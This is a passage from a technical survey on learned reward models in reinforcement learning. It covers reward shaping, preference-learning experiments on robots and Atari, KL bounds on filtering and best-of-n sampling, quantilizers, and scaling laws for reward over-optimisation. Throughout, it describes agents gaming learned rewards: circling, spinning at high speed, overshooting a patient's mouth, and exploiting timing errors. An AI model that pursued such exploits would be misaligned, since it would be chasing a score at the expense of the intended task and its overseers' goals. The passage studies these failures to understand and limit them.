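Circling earns a higher return because every extra step adds more reward. Any score that is positive on average has this effect, even if it contains no information about preferences. A positive constant b at each step adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode of T steps. With γ = 0.99, that is about 9.6b for ten steps and 63b for 100, so an agent that controls when the episode ends has an incentive to postpone it.

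The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, so the owner could subtract λ from every step in the circle example, giving counter-clockwise steps 0 and clockwise steps −λ. Circling then earns nothing and can never beat the 0.656 for reaching the target, so λ no longer has an upper limit. Going counter-clockwise beats going clockwise at every λ above about 0.057.

Subtracting too much causes the opposite problem. If the reward is negative at every step, the agent can increase its total reward by ending the episode early, even by falling over or crashing. Anyone who adds a learned reward to a task with variable episode length therefore has to choose the reward's zero point deliberately.

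When every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every return by the same amount and does no harm. But differences in the learned reward between steps can still lead the agent to abandon the task if another behaviour scores well enough at each step.

### The Reacher experiment

For the counter-clockwise arm, Rajaram and colleagues used the Reacher task from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. In the suite's usual settings, the easy target is a little over three times as wide as the hard one. The preferred set contained only hand-picked counter-clockwise movements to the easy target. The non-preferred set came from a policy that was trained on the task reward alone and moved in whichever direction was shorter. For targets in the upper half of the circle, that direction was often counter-clockwise, so many trajectories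 in the two sets were nearly the same.

This overlap makes the test harder than a plain contrast between two directions. The encoder received neither the target's location as an input nor an instruction that direction was what mattered. After training, Rajaram and colleagues split the trajectories by set and target location and compared their similarities. The encoder represented the two sets as similar where the movements agreed and as different where they diverged.

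Rajaram and colleagues then trained a policy online with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns a value network for continuous actions and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. At each step they added SARA's similarity score to the task reward. The arm lost some task reward by taking a counter-clockwise route to the hard target, though they don't say how much.

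A weight of 1 would be about nine times too large in the circle example, yet the Reacher arm didn't circle, probably because of how its task reward works. Reacher episodes have a fixed length, and the arm earns 1 for every step that its fingertip stays on the target. Each step of resting there earns 1 plus the score for resting, while each step of circling earns only the score for circling. Since SARA's scores lie between −1 and 1, circling earns more only if its score is more than 1 higher, which requires resting to score below zero. The preferred examples presumably include arms that have arrived and stopped, so resting should score reasonably well. A task that gave its reward only once, on arrival, would be a much harder test of plain addition.

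The experiment also involves less generalisation than it first seems to. The preferred set had no examples of the hard target's location, but the non-preferred set included clockwise movements to it. The encoder was therefore trained on those movements as non-preferred, and only had to score the counter-clockwise alternative higher. Rajaram and colleagues tested one preference on one simulated arm and did not compare SARA with another learned reward. Their result shows that adding the learned reward can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it will.

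### When the score depends on the past

SARA scores the whole trajectory up to the current step, so the same state and action can receive different rewards depending on what came before. Using such a score as a potential still makes the sum of shaping rewards telescope, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved a related result for potentials that change over time, which covers a reward model that is repeatedly refitted during training.

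A reward that depends on the arm's past movement is a problem for DDPG, which estimates the value of an action from the current state alone, on the assumption that the state contains everything relevant to future reward. If the arm reaches the same state after moving clockwise in one attempt and counter-clockwise in another, the value network is trained on two different rewards for the same input and can only average them. A policy that also takes only the current state as input may be unable to represent the best behaviour, which could depend on the route so far. Giving both networks a summary of the past would help, and SARA's 16-number vector could serve as one.

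Scoring the whole history can also weaken the connection between an action and its reward. SARA's encoder averages over all the steps so far. If an arm has moved counter-clockwise for 40 steps and then clockwise for ten, its history is still 80% counter-clockwise, so the last ten steps may lower its reward only slightly. An early mistake can also lower the reward for many correct steps that follow. Scoring only a recent window would reduce both effects, but the score would not reflect anything that happened earlier.

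### From task reward to preference reward

A fixed λ keeps the task reward and the preference in the same proportion throughout training. In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead moved an agent gradually from the task reward to the preference. Their method, ALIGN-GAP, is meant for game-playing agents, which often earn high scores in a style no person would use. It starts with a few episodes in the style people want and an agent already trained on the task reward.

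The reward model is a transformer trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of clips, one from the human data and one from the agent. The human clip always counts as preferred, without anyone comparing the two. The model therefore learns what distinguishes the two sources, which may include incidental features. It also can't be used to favor one human style over another unless the owner trains a separate model for each.

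ALIGN-GAP then changes the score in two ways. Calibration subtracts a baseline:

R_cal(τ) = R(τ) − R(τ′),

where τ is a trajectory from the current policy, and τ′ has the same states but the actions that the original agent would have taken in them. The calibrated reward starts at zero and becomes positive only when the new actions look more human than the old ones. Calibration also solves the zero-point problem, since any constant in R cancels.

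The second change is a curriculum, which sets the reward at time t to

(1 − α) × task reward + α × R_cal,

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1. In terms of the earlier formula, λ equals α/(1 − α), which is 1 halfway through training, 9 when α reaches 0.9, and infinite at the end. By then the task reward has gone, and the learned reward has to represent everything the agent should do.

Liu and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. The "human" data came from proxy agents trained on altered versions of the task reward, which has separate terms for staying healthy, moving forward and saving effort. Setting A removes the forward term, B removes the effort term, C multiplies the forward term by ten, and D multiplies the effort term by ten. Each proxy supplied only ten episodes. The table shows the absolute difference between each agent's return and the proxy's, measured on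 the ordinary task reward and averaged over the three robots. Smaller differences are better.

| Setting | Original agent | Fine-tuned with proxy data mixed in | Switched directly to the reward model | ALIGN-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no forward term | 83.3 | 85.1 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| B: no effort term | 12.6 | 3.6 | 69.4 | 2.2 |
| C: forward × 10 | 21.2 | 1.7 | 67.7 | 1.0 |
| D: effort × 10 | 16.2 | 24.8 | 89.7 | 6.4 |

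The direct switch caused severe losses in every setting except A, where the proxies barely move. On HalfCheetah with setting C, the proxy scored 105, but the agent scored about 0 after the switch. Liu and colleagues attribute these losses to the gap between the values the agent had learned for the old reward and those it needed for the new one. The reward's zero point may also have contributed on Hopper and Walker2d, whose episodes end when the robot falls. A model trained to tell the agent from the proxy may well give the agent negative scores, and falling early would then limit the total penalty. But HalfCheetah episodes don't end on a fall, and performance collapsed there too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

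A return close to the proxy's doesn't prove that an agent has a similar style, since the original HalfCheetah agent's return in setting C was within about two points of the proxy's before any alignment. The averages also don't show how much the runs varied. On Walker2d with setting B, ALIGN-GAP's average return was within three points of the proxy's, but the standard deviation was 26.

Liu and colleagues therefore also ranked nine agents by how closely they matched the proxy on the altered reward used to train it. ALIGN-GAP came first in ten of the 12 cases. Its average rank was 1.3, compared with 2.9 without calibration and 5.4 without the curriculum, so the gradual shift seems to matter more than the baseline. However, the original agent came last every time, even on HalfCheetah with setting C, where the switched agent had stopped running. When forward movement counts tenfold, an agent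 that barely moves should be much further from a fast proxy than the original agent is. This casts some doubt on the ranking, at least at the lower end.

The shift may not have to be very slow. Liu and colleagues also tried a schedule in which α reaches 0.39 after a tenth of training and 0.92 after half, and results on HalfCheetah were about the same. Both schedules end with almost no weight on the task reward. An owner who still cares about the task could stop at α = 0.5, but they didn't test this.

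The ALIGN-GAP experiments also included two Atari games. A clustering algorithm sorted recordings of play into styles, and ten episodes of each style were kept. In Space Invaders, the original agent shot most of the invaders, while one style concentrated on the second and fourth columns and another on the left side. Screenshots from the end of a game show the aligned agents leaving similar patterns of surviving invaders. Game-playing agents produced the recordings during their own training, so these styles are proxies for human ones, as in the locomotion tasks.

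### Asking labellers for reasons

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) kept the task reward throughout training and added a learned reward with a fixed weight. Their simulated off-road robot drives past obstacles to a goal. People compared 350 pairs of drives, where both drives in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. They chose the better drive and ticked their reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness.

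A small network reads features of each step, such as the distance to the goal and to the nearest obstacle, and outputs a reward. A second output predicts the reasons from the average of the network's internal vectors over the drive. The training loss has three parts:

loss = L_preference + 0.2 × L_reason + 0.001 × L_regularisation.

L_preference is the Bradley–Terry loss and L_reason is the cross-entropy for the ticked reasons. L_regularisation penalises the squared reward at each step and the squared change in reward between consecutive steps. The first penalty also helps to fix the arbitrary zero point by favouring the rewards closest to zero among those that fit the comparisons equally well. Nayak and colleagues then froze the network, normalised both rewards and trained the robot on the task reward plus λ times the learned one.

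With the learned reward added at λ = 0.2, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of test drives, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone. The average path length was about the same, at 10.9 and 11.0. If the 30 drives reported are the total for each method, the ten-point gain equals three drives.

Their comparison of the loss terms is more informative. Each table cell gives the result for λ = 0.1 and then for λ = 0.2. The last column shows how often three annotators chose the policy's drive in blind comparisons.

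| Loss for the reward model | Success (%) | Clearance from obstacles | Chosen by annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 / 65.0 | 1.82 / 1.78 | 33 / 23 |
| With reasons | 73.3 / 68.3 | 1.90 / 2.01 | 65 / 67 |
| With regularisation | 75.0 / 81.7 | 1.80 / 2.05 | 68 / 82 |
| With both | 78.3 / 73.3 | 1.99 / 2.18 | 67 / 80 |

A reward model trained only on preferences did not improve success over the task reward, and doubling its weight made all three measures slightly worse. Adding reasons helped, but regularisation on its own helped at least as much on most measures and gave the highest success rate. It is therefore unclear whether the reasons, which the method is named for, caused the improvement. An owner with limited time could try the regulariser first, since it requires no extra labelling.

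The numbers are also noisy. None of the four models reproduces the 77.5% from the main comparison at λ = 0.2, and the full model is four points off. Nayak and colleagues don't specify which policy each model was compared against in the blind tests, so the percentages are hard to compare across rows.

In this experiment, the task reward already penalised jerky control and driving close to obstacles, and the labellers chose drives for smoothness and clearance, so their preferences largely matched the task reward. This probably explains why success rose here, whereas the task reward fell in the Reacher experiment. The learned reward seems to have corrected the balance between terms that the programmer had already included.

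### Robometer on a real robot

Robometer can supply the entire reward, including the signal that the task is done. Liang and colleagues tried this on a real arm, starting from π₀, a pretrained robot policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts. π₀ produces actions by transforming random noise. They trained with DSRL, which leaves π₀ unchanged and learns which noise to feed it. This steers the robot among actions that π₀ can already produce.

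Robometer scored the video at every step and ended the episode when it predicted that the task was complete. In a second, two-stage task, a vision-language model first split the instruction into stages, and Robometer's predictions determined when to move to the next. People only had to put the objects back. For comparison, Liang and colleagues ran the same procedure with RoboReward. Each result is the success rate in 20 trials after 10,000 steps. Those steps took at most 45 minutes on the one-stage task.

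| Task | Before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The improvement over π₀ is large on both tasks. Robometer's advantage over RoboReward is less certain on the one-stage task, where it succeeded 17 times to RoboReward's 11. Fisher's exact test, which measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 on that task and about 0.004 on the two-stage task. Liang and colleagues report that Robometer's overall success rate is 2.5 times RoboReward's on average. This is the mean of the ratios for the two tasks, 1.5 and 3.5, while combining the successes from both tasks gives a ratio of 2.1.

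RoboReward often gave its top score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. It provided both the reward and the signal to stop, so each such mistake gave the robot full reward for the wrong action and ended the episode before it could do the right one. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so RoboReward might have done better with a person or a sensor deciding when to stop.

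This is strong evidence that a learned reward can guide training on a real robot, but not that it can add a preference to a task reward. Here the learned reward replaced the task reward, and a program generated the comparisons used to train it. The arm's owner would need a third component for the direction of movement. She could use Robometer to detect whether the arm has reached the target and add a small score, based on her own labels, for how it moved there.

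Liang and colleagues also combined Robometer with DreamZero, a robot policy built on a model that predicts what will happen next. Success again rose from 20% to 70%, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on DSRL.

### Filtering first, then training online

An owner with both recordings and a working arm can combine filtering and shaping. She can clone the best 100 attempts, then let the clone practise with the task reward and the learned reward combined. Cloning gives the arm some early successes to learn from. On average, a policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts for its first success, while one that succeeds 20% of the time, as π₀ did, needs five. The clone also starts close to the recorded behaviour that the labellers judged, where the learned score should be most reliable.

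In 2023, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta used this sequence to train Llama 2's chat model. They trained the early versions by filtering the model's own answers with a reward model, much as ReST does. For the final version, they added online reinforcement learning on the reward model's score after the filtering.

Cloning produces a policy but no value function, so the online training that follows starts with an untrained value network, and updates based on its estimates can quickly ruin the cloned policy. ALIGN-GAP's agents lost their skills after a sudden change of reward even though they began with trained value networks. The owner can reduce this risk by first keeping the cloned policy fixed while the value network trains on its experience, then raising λ gradually.

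Using one score for both stages also compounds its errors. If the reward model overrates jerky movements, the filter selects jerky recordings, and online training then rewards the clone for the same fault. Two reward models fitted to separate halves of the labels would be less likely to share accidental errors, though each would have half the data. They would still share any bias in the labellers' judgements.

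## How hard a learned reward can be optimised before it misleads

A reward model that overrates jerky movements does little harm if training can make those movements only slightly more common. Someone who uses the model to filter offline trajectories can calculate the largest possible increase in advance. Online training has no such limit unless the developer imposes one, and this is the main difference between the case for filtering and the case for shaping.

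### What a filter can do at worst

Keeping the top-scoring fraction q of the trajectories multiplies the share of each one kept by 1/q and removes the rest. For example, keeping 100 of 1,000 trajectories raises each kept trajectory's share of the data from a thousandth to a hundredth. However wrong the scores are, filtering cannot make any kind of trajectory more than 1/q times as common as it was.

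KL divergence expresses the change as a single number. It is the average, over the new distribution, of ln(new share / old share). After filtering, that ratio is 1/q for everything that remains, so

KL(filtered ‖ original) = ln(1/q).

Keeping the top tenth of recordings by learned reward gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the unfiltered data, and keeping the top hundredth gives 4.6. With 1,000 recordings, the maximum is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, reached when only one recording is kept.

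Suppose 20 of the 1,000 attempts (2%) are worthless but score higher than all the others because they exploit an error in the reward model. If the owner keeps the 100 highest-scoring attempts, these 20 make up 20% of her training set. If she keeps only 20, they make up all of it. The bound therefore allows a training set made up entirely of worthless attempts, but only if the fraction she keeps is no larger than the fraction that exploit the error.

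The best cut-off also depends on how informative the score is about the other 980 attempts. Say their true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and has a correlation of 0.5 with the score. The earlier formula for selection from a bell curve then gives these averages:

| Attempts kept | KL divergence (nats) | Exploits in the training set | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 2% | 49 |
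| 500 | 0.7 | 4% | 56 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 10% | 58 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 20% | 55 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 40% | 44 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 100% | 0 |

Average quality peaks when the filter keeps about 200 attempts. When it keeps only 50, average quality is lower than with no filter, so filtering can over-optimise a learned reward too. The owner doesn't know how many exploits her data contain, but she can calculate the worst case for any given number.

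The bound applies only to the selected data. A policy trained to imitate that data can still drift into states that appear in none of the recordings.

Repeated rounds of filtering also multiply the bound. In a scheme like ReST, the model generates new data after each round. If every round keeps the best tenth, a behaviour can become up to 1,000 times as common over three rounds, so it could grow from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%.

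Relabelling has no 1/q bound because the offline algorithm selects steps instead of whole trajectories. In the earlier task with 20 junctions, the policy can make the best route about a million times as common, a change of 13.9 nats, just by doubling the frequency of one recorded action at each junction. This is the benefit of stitching, but if the reward model is wrong at the junctions, the algorithm can favour a bad route by the same factor.

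### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

With language models, developers can also select answers when someone uses the model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than n times as likely, and the KL divergence from the original policy is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, we can rank each possible answer by the fraction u of the policy's answers that score below it. Without ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer and has density nuⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n. Averaging ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over that density gives the formula exactly, and ties can only lower the result.

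For n = 10, the formula gives 1.4 nats, compared with 2.3 for a filter that keeps the top tenth. Best-of-10 optimises less strongly because sometimes all ten answers it draws are mediocre and it must return one. If 2% of answers exploit an error, best-of-10 returns such an answer 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and best-of-50 does so 64% of the time. If a filter kept the top fiftieth, every answer it kept could be one that exploits the error.

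Jessica Taylor designed an agent around the same cap. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as the actions people usually take, and draws one at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the best. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, illustrates the problem with maximising through an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

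A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for any kind of harm the score leaves out. If ordinary trading strategies cause a crash once in a million uses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 uses.

Filtering followed by perfect cloning is a quantilizer whose base distribution is the dataset. The guarantee is therefore weak if the dataset is full of dangerous attempts. The cap also applies to good behaviour. If one attempt in 10,000 is brilliant, keeping the top hundredth of attempts can raise the share of brilliant ones to at most 1%.

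### Why online training has no cap

An agent that learns online produces its own data. Each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and the reward model then scores new attempts from the updated policy. Over many small updates, a movement that the untrained arm would make once in a billion attempts can become the only thing it does. This is a change of about 20.7 nats, and a filter would need around a billion recordings to find one example of that movement.

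Training also pushes the agent towards states that the reward model overrates and away from those it underrates. Suppose the agent can reach 1,000 states that no labeller has judged, and the model's errors there are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The largest overestimate will be about 3.2 on average. In shaping, the task reward counters this push only while the agent would lose more task reward than it would gain in weighted preference reward. This was no longer true for the circling arm once the preference weight was too high.

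The endless volleys in Pong came from an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training. Agents trained this way did poorly. They explain that the agent visits different states as it improves, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. Their results are averaged over five runs for each simulated robotics task, with 700 computer-generated labels per run, and three runs for each Atari game, with 5,500 labels per run.

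However, this experiment doesn't distinguish over-optimisation from gaps in the reward model's training data. A reward model trained only on clumsy play may have no useful information about good play, so an agent can fail without finding any exploit.

### Frozen reward models

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, started instead from reward models that had already trained a successful agent. In each of nine games, an agent first imitated human demonstrations, then trained alongside a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. A program answered these comparisons using the game score. Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

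Although the new agent had the finished reward model from the beginning, it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

This is better evidence of over-optimisation than the early-label experiment, because the same reward models had worked for the first agents. The models' labels covered the situations those agents had reached. A new agent can take a different path through the game and find situations that the models overrate.

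Ibarz and colleagues point to imprecise timing as one cause. The learned reward usually followed the game score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25 steps. For example, if a model gives a reward slightly before the agent picks up a key, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

The other six games had no comparable collapse, so training on a fixed reward model doesn't always fail. The three games with a collapse are hard to explore. Two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, rarely give points, so most pairs of clips from them tie and provide little information. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when labelling had stopped, which matters when choosing safeguards.

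They also trained agents on human labels, and some of those failures came from the labels themselves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would have the same faults.

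### Causal confusion

A reward model can also rely on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in its training data. Researchers call this causal confusion, or reward confusion in reward learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a related mistake in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so agents can confuse running right with getting the coin.

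Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In one, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In the other two, an assistive robot has to feed a patient or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They created recordings of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, and a program compared the recordings using the true reward. They then fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons and trained policies on it for a million steps.

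Each pair of values in the table gives the result for the policy trained on the learned reward, then for the policy trained on the true reward. Accuracy is the share of comparisons between new recordings that the reward model predicted correctly. All policy results are averages of three runs.

| Task | Accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
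| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the good policy did, so reinforcement learning had optimised the reward successfully and the fault was in the reward model.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. In the recordings, higher joint speeds went with slightly higher true reward, and the reward model had learned this weak correlation. If the recorded speeds go up to 5 and the model adds 0.01 per step for each unit of speed, speed adds at most 0.05 per step and rarely changes the result of a comparison. At a speed of 200, it adds 2 per step and outweighs everything else.

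The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the patient's mouth but sometimes continued past it and behind the head. The reward model had learned to favour a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. Nearly all the recordings approached the mouth from the front, where the two distances fall together.

More comparisons of the same recordings would probably not have corrected either mistake. The 52,326 labels match the number of possible pairs among 324 trajectories exactly, so they appear to cover a modest set of behaviours. The training data lacked recordings of fast spinning, or of spoons behind heads, for the program to label as bad.

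Removing inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input, the spoon's position, is one the reward model needs. Missing inputs can be just as harmful. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot spilled the food on the way to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The 97% with full information is far above the 60% in the table, so results on this task evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

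The same reward models might have worked well as filters. They ordered between 93% and 98% of pairs of new recordings correctly, so the recordings they scored highest were probably good. The recordings also didn't contain the fast spinning that ruined the online policy, so a filter couldn't have selected it. This is an inference, because Tien and colleagues didn't train a policy to imitate the highest-scoring recordings, but it suggests how a model can be good enough for filtering yet useless as the only reward for online training.

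### Scaling curves for selection and reinforcement learning

The experiments with games and robots show that training against a learned reward can go too far, but they don't measure how far is too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for language models. Human labels for every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used it to label 90,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's outputs.

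The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

In both curves, α sets how quickly the score rises and β how quickly it turns down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and all the improvement is gone at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

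Leo Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is stronger support for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. This threshold doesn't carry over to robots, since the reward models for Hopper and Walker2d learned something useful from a few hundred comparisons or fewer. In a comparison of just two policy sizes, the larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

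Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. The two curves therefore don't show whether selection is safer at a given KL divergence. When Leo Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. So a filter at 2.3 nats is not necessarily ten times safer than an online policy at 23. The filter's advantage is that its limit is known before training starts.

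The fall in the gold score also shows that the proxy's errors are not just random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance).

If the gold score and the noise in the proxy have equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. This kind of noise makes optimisation less effective but can't make the gold score fall. Leo Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the model may continue to reward length even when it no longer improves the answer.

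The gold model also gave consistent labels, whereas people make mistakes and may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. The experiment doesn't include this second source of over-optimisation, so the problem is probably worse with human labels than its curves show.

### Later work on the curves

Later experiments have confirmed the overall rise and fall, including for methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes policies trained directly on preferences. There was no proxy reward to measure, and GPT-4's judgements of the answers served as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well as the formula. The rise and fall is therefore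 better established than the exact formula. The result also weakens the argument that OPPO and DPPO avoid over-optimisation by leaving out the reward model, though nobody has shown that the same curve holds for those two methods.

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for how the number of comparisons changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

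√min(log M, K).

The argument treats training as picking from a large pool of answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats from a random choice can gain at most σ√(2K). The preference data set a second limit, because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. Even if the policy could identify the best of these, its expected gain would be at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two limits applies.

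If every answer is relevant (p = 1), 500 comparisons support about 6.9 nats of useful optimisation and 50,000 support about 11.5. With 100 times as many labels, the maximum gain therefore rises by only 29%, from 3.7σ to 4.8σ. A KL budget much larger than the logarithm of the number of comparisons brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with newer and larger models than those used in 2022. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) and fitted better than growth proportional to M or its square root.

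The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. It gives an upper limit and a procedure that comes close to it, but the true reward doesn't decline as K grows in either. The theory also assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers it doesn't include. Reward models are useful because they generalise to such answers, and the spinning arm and the feeding robot failed because their reward models generalised wrongly. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to when further optimisation stops helping, but it can't predict how much damage continuing would do.

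### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence, so that the agent maximises

average learned reward − b × KL divergence,

where b sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how often X is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for 1/t³ but not for e⁻ᵗ.

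If a policy behaves as before, except that outcomes scoring above t now occur with probability 1/t, those outcomes alone add at least t × 1/t = 1 to the average learned reward. The rest of the policy's behaviour barely changes. The next table shows how far the policy has to move from the original.

| Score t | New share of outcomes above t | KL divergence, tail 1/t³ | KL divergence, tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
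| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

The KL divergence required approaches 1 nat with the light tail, so the penalty works as intended, but it approaches zero with the heavy tail. At t = 1,000, a penalty of 10 per nat subtracts only 0.13, much less than the reward gained. The policy can therefore obtain arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence by making the extreme outcomes somewhat more common. If V is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly raise its average, so the policy is essentially no better than the original one.

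The argument requires the learned reward to have heavy tails under the original policy, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value. For policies, as opposed to simple distributions, the proof also assumes that actions have deterministic results and that the return depends only on the final state. These assumptions suit a language model, whose final state is the finished text, but they don't directly cover a robot that earns reward at every step in an unpredictable world. The theorem shows only that bad policies with high rewards exist. Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds.

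They proved a similar result for selection, which applies to filters. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the score threshold without limit brings the average true value of the selected outcomes back to the average of the whole distribution. An extremely strict filter therefore selects outcomes for their errors and does no better or worse than random choice. The exploits in the earlier example did more damage because their errors depended on quality, with the highest scores going to worthless attempts.

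If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value can instead rise without limit in the same models of optimisation. But light tails aren't enough without independence. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for answers within one standard deviation of average are noisy. A high enough threshold will then select almost entirely from these mediocre answers, because a large error is more likely than an exceptional answer.

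Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open language reward models, with 1.4 and seven billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for random text looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's rewards for text written by a language model. The larger model's rewards for random text were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme. Using its best result 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measured the whole reward rather than the error alone, and they could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts.

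If reward models are usually light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors in those experiments depended on true value, as they did for the spinning arm. For robots, the form of the score also matters. SARA's similarity score and Robometer's progress score have fixed ranges, so neither can have a heavy tail over episodes of limited length, whereas a Bradley–Terry network could give very large scores to states far outside the recordings. But even a bounded score can mislead, as it did with the circling arm, which earned only the same small bonus at every step.

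## Whether tests of a reward model predict what it will do in training

A good test result does not guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. The reward models behind the spinning arm and the overshooting spoon had predicted about 97% of new comparisons correctly. Whether a test is useful depends on how the score will be used.

### Three common tests

**Accuracy on held-out preferences** is the share of comparisons kept out of training that the model predicts correctly. Anyone with labelled comparisons can compute it, but it is imprecise when labels are scarce. With 20 of 100 pairs held out, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nine points. Labelling mistakes also distort it. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%.

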